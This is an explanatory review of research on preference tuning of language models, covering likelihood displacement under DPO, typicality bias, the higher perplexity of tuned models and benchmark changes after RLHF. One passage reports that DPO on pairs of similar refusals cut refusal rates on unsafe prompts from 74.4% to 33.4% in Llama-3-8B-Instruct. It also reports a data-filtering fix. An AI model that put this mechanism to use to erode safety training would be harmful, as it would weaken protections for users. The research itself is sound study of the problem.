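| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

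The probability went to harmless variants when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but some of it went to tokens that mean the opposite when the two had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues got similar results from base models without SFT, so SFT on the preferred answers cannot be the only cause.

They trace the effect to the model's internal geometry. A language model represents the context as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by comparing that embedding with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If "No" is preferred to "Never" and their vectors are very similar, most of what they share cancels out, plausibly including the negation, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No". Yuan and colleagues could prove that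 preferred one-token answers become more likely because their proof kept the hidden embeddings fixed.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected answers, then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each centred on a different CHES percentile. Preferred answers lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores and gained likelihood in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating two answers, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

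In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests, to prefer refusals. They sampled two of the model's answers to each unsafe prompt, and for over 70% of the prompts both were refusals. Training reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. This training did not encourage helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

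Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall in refusals. Discarding 95% of the data is drastic, but keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so displacement there may often be benign. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue, but argues that pairs of similar answers may contain useful information even if they are unsuitable for a loss based on the gap. Its method instead searches for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

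### Is higher likelihood better?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the best models are those that give preferred answers the highest likelihood, as we would expect if displacement were simply damage. They trained two instruction-tuned Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods with six settings each. They tracked the likelihood of preferred answers and the chance of beating other models on 433 prompts.

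Performance was usually best when the likelihood of preferred answers and the gap between preferred and rejected ones were in the middle of their ranges, not at their highest, and it often declined when the gap was very wide. A curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line for both models, though its extra parameter would have reduced the error somewhat in any case.

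Shi and colleagues suggest that a slight fall in likelihood lets the model vary its answers, which helps with unfamiliar prompts. If the fall goes too far, irrelevant or nonsensical tokens become more likely. For DPO and one of the related methods, the point where the fall became harmful often coincided with a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which suggests that the model had begun to assign more probability to the wrong ones. On two factual question-answering datasets, however, models with higher likelihood for preferred answers scored better.

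The evidence is mostly correlational, and a closed-source reward model, rather than people, judged which answers won. But the result makes sense given where preferred answers come from. If a much stronger model or a careful expert wrote them, raising their likelihood is sensible. If the policy sampled both answers, the winner may be mediocre, and copying its wording is less useful than learning what made it better than the other answer.

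### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy for displacement is to put next-token training back into the preference loss:

total loss = DPO loss − α log policy(w)

The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, which Lambert divides by the answer's length. Meta used a similar term for Llama 3.1, as did NVIDIA for Nemotron. Adding this term does not rule out displacement. In the example where the preferred answer fell from 0.10 to 0.05, the DPO loss dropped by 0.108 while −log policy(w) rose by 0.693, so the total loss still goes down unless α is above about 0.16.

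With a large enough weight, the term makes preferred answers more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, methods that include such a term consistently raised the likelihood of preferred summaries. Their equations also predict that a stronger push on the preferred answer makes it harder to lower the likelihood of a similar rejected answer. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

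Higher likelihood does not always lead to better answers. When Shi and colleagues added the term to DPO with various weights, it made little difference to performance unless it changed the likelihood, and raising the likelihood could push a model past the range where it performed best. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers, at 0.03. The added term was initially about as large as the DPO loss at a weight of 0.5, but only about 6% as large at 0.03.

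*Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies a problem with giving the likelihood term a larger weight, α. DPO's updates shrink as the model learns to separate the answers in each pair, while α stays constant. If α is large enough to fully correct DPO's faults, the likelihood term eventually dominates, so training resembles SFT and is more likely to overfit.

Other attempts change the preference loss itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that yield a more stable version of DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts for answer length and adds a term that helps preserve probability. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, ordinary DPO lowered the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 2.8 points, and this second method lowered it by 1.0. This suggests that some of the harm comes from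 the form of the loss rather than from the preferences.

### When raters favour likely text

Raters can also prefer answers that the base model already makes likely. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

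To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then tested whether the answer that a base model found more likely, on average per token, was also the one that people rated as more helpful. Their model of the reward was

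r(y) = r_true(y) + α log reference(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias (not the weight of the likelihood term above). The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in likelihood to one above it raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

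They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. Five base models assigned the preferred answer the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker because it did not control for correctness, and because GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers in one of the datasets. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing, to which base models also assign a higher likelihood.

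The consequences for training follow from the closed-form optimum, which multiplies the reference by exp(r(y)/β). The bias contributes a factor of exp((α/β) log reference(y)), which is just reference(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore

target(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The exponent is 1 when there is no bias. Any positive bias raises it above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones even when all are equally useful. Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the exponent to 6, and they become 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. A stronger KL penalty (a larger β) reduces this sharpening but cannot remove it.

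In this case, preference training exaggerates what the base model learned instead of opposing it. The ranking of the jokes stays the same, and the reference assigns a higher probability to the policy's typical output than to its own average output. But the policy is worse at predicting jokes drawn from the reference. Its loss on them is 0.06 nats higher than the reference's with an exponent of 2 and 1.04 nats higher with an exponent of 6.

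The strength of the sharpening in real models is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from average log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. The exponent would then be 1.03 at β = 0.1, which is barely any sharpening, but almost 4 at β = 0.001.

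## How much worse do preference-tuned models predict ordinary text?

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of several base models and their tuned versions on the same human writing, and the tuned versions had consistently higher (worse) perplexity. It is less clear whether tuned models have lost the ability to predict text or still have that ability but mostly don't use it.

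### Nine collections of text

The base models were Meta's Llama 2 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two assistants built on it, Meta's own Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and compared OLMo with its own tuned version. They used nine collections of text in four groups:

- Wikipedia, scientific papers and C4, a large sample of web pages, which are all typical pretraining material
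- BBC stories and scientific papers from after the models' development
- Humpback, a set of instructions with answers
- conversations with assistants, from a dataset called OASST1 and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets

The tuned models had higher perplexity in all four groups. This is not surprising for web pages and scientific papers, since RLHF doesn't train a model to predict them. But the tuned models were also worse at predicting instructions and chats, which are much closer to what they learn from.

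Preference-tuned models may be worse at predicting even conversations. As in the earlier example with ten good answers, a model can write better answers while becoming worse at predicting the ones people wrote. Conversations also include the user's messages, which SFT often does little to train the model to predict.

The experiment is better evidence that perplexity rises than of how much it rises. Li and colleagues plot the increases without giving the numbers, and they did not repeat the training with several random seeds, which they say would have cost too much. They also compare the models only before SFT and after preference training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages. SFT may well account for much of the increase, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it damaged unrelated skills far more than reinforcement learning did.

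### A second chance to learn

Li and colleagues next gave both base and tuned models extra next-token training on text from each collection. The tuned models still predicted the text worse than the base models did, even when it consisted of instructions and chats. They should have caught up if tuning had made only a superficial change.

The paper does not state how much text this extra training used, which could affect the result. Suppose a tuned model starts with an extra loss of 0.2 nats, and every million tokens of training halves the gap. The gap would be 0.1 nats after one million tokens and a negligible 0.0002 after ten million, so a short run could make temporary damage look lasting. To tell whether the damage lasts, we would need to see how the gap changes as training continues.

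The test shows that a light reminder is not enough for a tuned model to fully match its base model. Li and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that recovering the ability is at least not trivial.

### Ranking tokens without using probabilities

A tuned model could have higher perplexity just because it is overconfident. Suppose three possible next tokens have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If tuning squared these probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, the model would assign 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and its average loss would rise from 0.90 to 1.02 nats. But the tokens would still be in the right order, and taking square roots and rescaling would restore the original probabilities exactly, so the model would have lost no information needed to predict well.

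To check this, Li and colleagues used the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one, regardless of the probabilities it assigns them. They ran it on Lambada, a test that Askell and colleagues also used, in which a model has to predict the last word of a narrative passage.

| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
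| 7B Chat | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B Chat | 66.5% | 8.64 |

Tuning also worsened the ranking of candidate words, so overconfidence cannot explain the whole increase in perplexity. The smaller model guessed the right word much less often after tuning. The larger one guessed it almost as often, so its extra wrong guesses probably came mostly from passages that were already hard for it, where the right word fell further down the list. These results cover only the final words of stories, and tuning may harm the ranking more or less in code or news reports.

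### Confidence in their own writing

Tuned models are very good at predicting their own text. When the tuned models in *Predicting vs. Acting* continued text they had generated, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7, both on their own text and on human-written text.

This difference compounds quickly over a sentence. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, the most likely 20-token sentence would appear about 12% of the time. At 0.7, it would appear less than 0.1% of the time.

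On human text, the tuned models gave non-negligible probability (more than one in a hundred million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so they were not unusually confident. Their narrowness therefore seems to depend on context and is strongest when a model is continuing its own answer. This is another reason to doubt that general overconfidence explains the higher perplexity.

Li and colleagues also studied how this confidence affects long answers. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base and tuned versions of Llama 2. They used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and drops the rest. With a total of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is certain to be picked, so the method encourages repetition. To make the comparison fairer, they used 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the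 base models, which made the variety of short phrases similar.

The tuned models still repeated long passages across answers far more often. For a typical prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of a tuned model's answers, almost twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

To see where the repeats fell, the researchers lined up the answers with MAFFT, a program for aligning DNA and protein sequences. They defined an "anchor span" as a passage of at least 30 characters that appears at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers. When they asked Llama 2 70B Chat for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of its answers contained the same anchor spans in the same order, with varying text in between. The base model's answers did not share such a pattern.

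Li and colleagues interpret anchor spans as an implicit blueprint that helps the model write a long, coherent answer. They also trained a linear predictor on the activations of Llama 2 7B, and it forecast tokens up to three steps past the next one more accurately for the tuned model than for the base model. The higher accuracy may reflect planning, but it may also reflect that the tuned model's text is easier to forecast, which they acknowledge. A model that always uses the same phrases would do well on this test whether or not it planned.

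The base model's activations forecast the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activations forecast the base model's text. This fits the idea that the tuned model writes a subset of what the base model could have written. We would also expect this pattern when reverse KL is small and forward KL is large.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found the same asymmetry in models trained with rewards for correct answers. During training, the model's new solutions to mathematics problems became more likely under the base model, while the base model's own solutions, right or wrong, became less likely under the trained model. These solutions are reasoning written by models, so the result is little evidence about newspaper articles, but it shows that a model can keep writing text that is likely under its base model while getting worse at predicting what the base model would write.

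### Does acting well require predicting badly?

Li and colleagues argue that flaws in current methods don't fully explain why tuned models predict text less well. They call base models "world models" because these predict what could come next in any document, and tuned models "agent models" because they act towards a goal.

1. A prompt almost never specifies everything about the desired answer. A good predictor keeps all the plausible continuations open, including many that a user would not want.
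2. A long answer gives the model many chances to go wrong. With a 0.1% chance of an incoherent token at each step, an answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The real risk may be higher, because a base model that has made a mistake tends to continue in the same vein.
3. Planning works best when the planner controls what happens next.
4. An agent therefore benefits from making its own future text predictable, while a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty that human text really has.
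5. A model of fixed capacity must give up some of one ability to gain the other.

For the third step, they use the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which gives the value of a situation s as

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

For a language model, s is the text so far and a is an action, such as choosing a token. R is the immediate reward, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and P is the probability that the action leads to the new situation s′. If P is the same for every action, the agent can't affect what comes next, so planning is pointless. If the agent can choose its next situation freely, it does at least as well as chance, because an average is never higher than the maximum. For example, if one continuation is worth 10 and another is worth 2, a coin toss gives 6 on average, while choosing the better one gives 10.

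These steps make a good case that an assistant should be able to predict its own answers, but the equation does not show that it must become worse at predicting other people's writing. A model can behave differently on each task if the context shows which one it faces, as the argument from separate contexts implies. The results for tuned models on human text partly support this, since the models were very confident about their own answers but not about what people had written.

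The argument therefore depends on whether Llama 2 lacked the capacity to do both tasks well, which Li and colleagues do not measure. If it did, a larger model should presumably lose less predictive accuracy. In the Shannon Game, the fall in exact matches shrank from 11.7 percentage points at 7 billion parameters to 1.1 at 70 billion, but the number of extra wrong guesses hardly changed, at 2.4 and 2.5. Two sizes of one model on one test are too little evidence to tell whether capacity explains the loss.

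A trade-off can also exist without being large. When a model's capacity is fixed, learning almost any new skill could in principle make it slightly worse at an old one. The paper doesn't estimate how small this decline could be, so the perplexity gap in its experiments could be mostly avoidable. It suggests working around the problem with a system that uses an agent model to act and a world model to simulate and predict.

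### Lost or unused?

Later work suggests that much of a base model's ability to continue ordinary text survives tuning. In 2025, the researcher Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-20b back into something resembling a base model. According to VentureBeat, Morris reasoned that a very small change should restore the old behaviour if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights. The altered model stopped reasoning step by step and went back to continuing generic text.

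Morris's update was too small to teach the model a large part of what it knew about human writing, so most of that knowledge must already have been there. But a model that behaves like a base model does not necessarily predict text as well as one. OpenAI has not released the original base version of gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can't compare how well the two models predict the same text.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a theory of why pretraining is so persistent. It treats a language model as a compressor, which is equivalent to a predictor because a text the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. A text with a probability of 1/1024, for example, takes 10 bits. According to this theory, when further training disturbs a model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. There is far more pretraining data than preference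 data, so the model should keep most of what it learned in pretraining and forget preference training much sooner. The paper calls this property elasticity.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the experiments behind the theory. Training a model to undo alignment consistently produced a lower training loss than training it towards alignment. Models with more alignment training returned to their earlier behaviour faster when disturbed, and larger models declined more steeply at first, then more slowly. The theory rests on a specific assumption about how the data are distributed, and its developers could not test it systematically through the whole of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

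The tuned models' failure to catch up after extra training is compatible with elasticity. Elasticity is about which behaviour changes faster, whereas the extra training tested whether the tuned models fully caught up. A tuned model could recover most of its base model's behaviour quickly and still predict each token slightly worse. The base models also had the same extra training, so the tuned models had to catch up with models that were changing too. Together, the results suggest that tuning leaves most of the ability in place but unused, and that it may also do some damage that takes longer to repair.

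### Newer models

No one appears to have published a comparison like Li and colleagues' for the large models of 2025 and 2026, though it would not be hard to do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using web text, code and other material newer than the models' training data. Ivanov was studying another question and did not measure the finished models, but running them on the same text would give a much better answer than results from Llama 2.

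Recent results for very small models show how much perplexity depends on the text used for tuning. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model with 135 million parameters that was tuned with SFT on 10,000 examples from the relevant domain, then with 250 steps of RLHF. Its perplexity was lower than that of the public instruction-tuned version on all three datasets (7.4 against 8.5, 19.2 against 19.8, and 25.1 against 34.3). A model can therefore go through RLHF and still predict a particular kind of text better than another tuned model, though these figures don't show whether it also beat its own base model.

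*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict the idea that tuning makes models worse at representing the world. It tested whether models know how characteristics are distributed in real populations, comparing base and tuned versions from families such as Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 3. In every family, the tuned version did at least as well as the base model, although all the models did poorly. Since the benchmark tests knowledge through set tasks, a tuned model's skill at following instructions may have helped it. Tuned models could still have higher perplexity, because knowing a fact about a population is different from predicting the exact words someone will use to state it.

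### Perplexity as a measure of capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing views on how useful perplexity is, in a debate about how to limit the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On this view, perplexity is a good way to compare developers' progress and could inform shared safety standards.

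OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* post gives the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of its base models on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is an average per token, so its effect compounds over a passage. If the logarithms are natural, it makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about three million times as likely.

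Earlier research also supports using loss to compare base models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data.

Later training weakens the link between loss and capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrates this by comparing loss with a capability index called AECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

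| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than o3 and still scored 12 points lower. (The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable, because each company measures them on its own code.)

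These numbers don't show that reinforcement learning left o3 as good at predicting text as GPT-4o. As Kaplan explains, pretraining loss describes the raw model and does not depend on later stages of training. It would be the same even if reinforcement learning had made the finished model terrible at predicting code. The published curves therefore don't show how much prediction suffers during preference training.

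Capability can rise a great deal without better pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Ivanov estimated this for open-weight models by fitting a line that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference, which reduces the concern that perplexity on code mainly reflects a growing emphasis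 on programming. But the estimate comes from only 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones.

Prediction can also improve without a matching gain in measured capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Capability indices show no similar acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note suggests a possible reason, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Progress in this skill could raise benchmark scores with little change in perplexity. Pachocki's post also says that step-by-step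 reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

Perplexity and accuracy can rank models differently, even for single predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one, because a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose two models answer a series of questions, each with two possible answers. The first is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.8, so its average loss is 0.50 nats. The second is right 85% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 0.99, so its average loss is 0.70 nats. The second model is more accurate but has higher perplexity, because when it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only 0.01.

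According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As an extreme example of perplexity diverging from ability, Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

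## Do benchmark scores fall after preference training?

Preference training lowers some benchmark scores and raises others. InstructGPT's scores fell on several tests in 2022, while studies of later models have mostly found smaller increases and decreases. Scores can depend as much on how researchers run a test as on how developers trained the model.

### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of three sizes on public benchmarks. The table gives scores before and after RLHF with few-shot prompts, which include worked examples before the question, unlike zero-shot prompts. These versions of InstructGPT had no next-token updates on pretraining text during RLHF.

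| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 58.9 → 48.1 | 62.3 → 52.3 | 69.8 → 52.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 → 21.6 | 30.1 → 27.1 | 35.3 → 27.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 → 53.0 | 67.7 → 67.1 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 → 21.7 | 35.5 → 30.0 | 39.9 → 26.6 |

SQuAD v2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the expected ones, and BLEU does something similar for translations. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that best fits a description of an everyday activity. All four scores fell at every model size, and the largest model lost the most on every test.

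Other scores rose. The 175B model's score for judging whether one passage implies another went from 61% to 71%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that have popular but false answers, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt showing it how to follow instructions. Those figures are for the version trained with additional updates on pretraining text, which recovered most of the lost benchmark performance. Labelers liked the version without those updates about as much. The benchmarks also covered little of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

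Most of the decline in reading comprehension seems to have come from reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, the 175B model still scored 65.9 on SQuAD and 35.9 on DROP. RLHF started from a different SFT model, but that model was trained for only two passes over the example answers, with some pretraining text mixed in, so its scores had probably fallen even less.

The scoring may exaggerate the losses. Suppose the expected answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "The 25 to 44 age group had the second most people". If the scorer ignores the word "the", three of the nine remaining words match, and a correct answer gets an F1 of only 0.5. A model that has learned to write in full sentences would lose points this way. But worked examples show the model that answers should be short, and SQuAD scores fell nearly as much with examples (17.8 points) as without them (20.6). Either the tuned model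 did not follow the format, or it read less accurately.

HellaSwag doesn't require the model to write anything. Ouyang and colleagues counted the ending with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice, so the score partly measures next-token prediction. A drop in the score may reflect how tuning changes the model's probabilities more than any change in its common sense.

### Larger models in 2022 and 2023

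In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of many sizes with RLHF, without SFT on human-written answers, and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy, in some cases severely. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the tuned models beat their base versions on zero-shot tests and matched them on few-shot tests.

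Since the advantage disappeared when the prompt included examples, RLHF may mostly have taught the large models to recognise what a question was asking for, something they can also learn from examples. The experiment may also have favoured the large models in two ways. Bai and colleagues had collected their human feedback using 52B models, so the training data suited models of that size. They also listed the options in multiple-choice prompts, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

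The pattern was the same for programming. Bai and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the preference data, to models already trained on Python code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, small models got worse and large ones got better. For the 52B model, the team tried ten combinations of sampling settings and compared the best results from each version. The RLHF version solved more problems whether it had one try or a hundred. However, the gains were modest, and prompting the base code model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

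InstructGPT's losses were greatest at 175 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent them. HellaSwag scores fell for InstructGPT but rose for Anthropic's large models. The two teams' training recipes and test formats differed too much to tell why.

*GPT-Fathom* (2023) compared several generations of OpenAI's models. SFT significantly improved the original GPT-3 on most benchmarks. With a stronger base model, code-davinci-002, the SFT version did slightly worse on most tests, and the version that also had RLHF did about the same or slightly worse. Coding was the exception in both cases. One explanation is that a strong base model can already answer questions from a few examples, so it gains less than a weak one from learning how to do so.

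OpenAI found almost no average change for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including law school admission tests, high-school subjects and wine theory. The average went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Individual exams moved much more:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
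| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell. Much of this variation is probably noise. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the rise from 20% to 32% is only three more correct answers. Judging by the spread of the changes, the standard error of the average change is about 1.3 points, so the comparison rules out a large general loss but not a loss of about two points. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of asking them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

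An outside test was less favourable to the tuned model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that the base version typically did 3% to 5% better than the released version on 14 sets of medical questions. On US licensing questions with four options, the base version scored 86.1% and the released version 81.4% when given five examples, and 84.5% and 78.9% when given none. The researchers steered the models' output towards the option letters, so refusals and rambling answers cannot explain the gap.

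Differences in subject and procedure may explain why the two studies got different results. OpenAI's exams included one set of medical questions, and GPT-4's score there fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, about the same drop as in the medical study. GPT-4 may simply have lost a little in medicine. In OpenAI's tests, the model also wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, whereas in the medical study it had to give the letter immediately. Tuned models may depend more on working through an answer in writing, but neither study tested this directly.

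### Recent models with twenty tries

These models are now several generations old. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight newer open-weight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tests were GSM8K (school-level word problems), Math-500 (harder math problems) and MedCalc (clinical calculations). A model passed a question if any of its 20 attempts was right.

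| Test | Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, eight examples | Llama 3 70B | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K, eight examples | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K, eight examples | Kimi K2 | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K, no examples | Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | about 58% |
| GSM8K, no examples | Kimi K2 | 98.9% | about 68% |
| Math-500 | Llama 3 3B | 29.0% | 67.2% |
| Math-500 | SmolLM 3B | 72.0% | 86.2% |
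| Math-500 | Kimi K2 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| MedCalc, no examples | Qwen3 14B | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| MedCalc, no examples | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| MedCalc, no examples | Kimi K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% |

Large base models did slightly better than their tuned versions on GSM8K, while small models gained a great deal from tuning on Math-500. Part of the base models' advantage comes from the metric, which is called pass@20. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once is

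pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any try. It solves 20% of the problems with one try each and nearly 99% within twenty. Another model always solves the same 90% of problems and never solves the rest, so it gets 90% either way. Someone who wants one reliable answer should choose the second model, but pass@20 ranks the first one higher. Varied attempts raise pass@20 scores, and tuned models tend to repeat themselves.

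Pass@20 is still a reasonable measure. It is arguably closer to what a model is capable of than success on the first try, which better reflects what a user gets. *GPT-Fathom* found that SFT and RLHF can convert much of a model's success within 100 tries at programming problems into success on the first try. A developer might gladly accept that trade even if the model could solve slightly fewer problems in total. Tuning also doesn't always reduce success over many tries, since the RLHF model in Anthropic's coding experiment stayed ahead at 100 tries.

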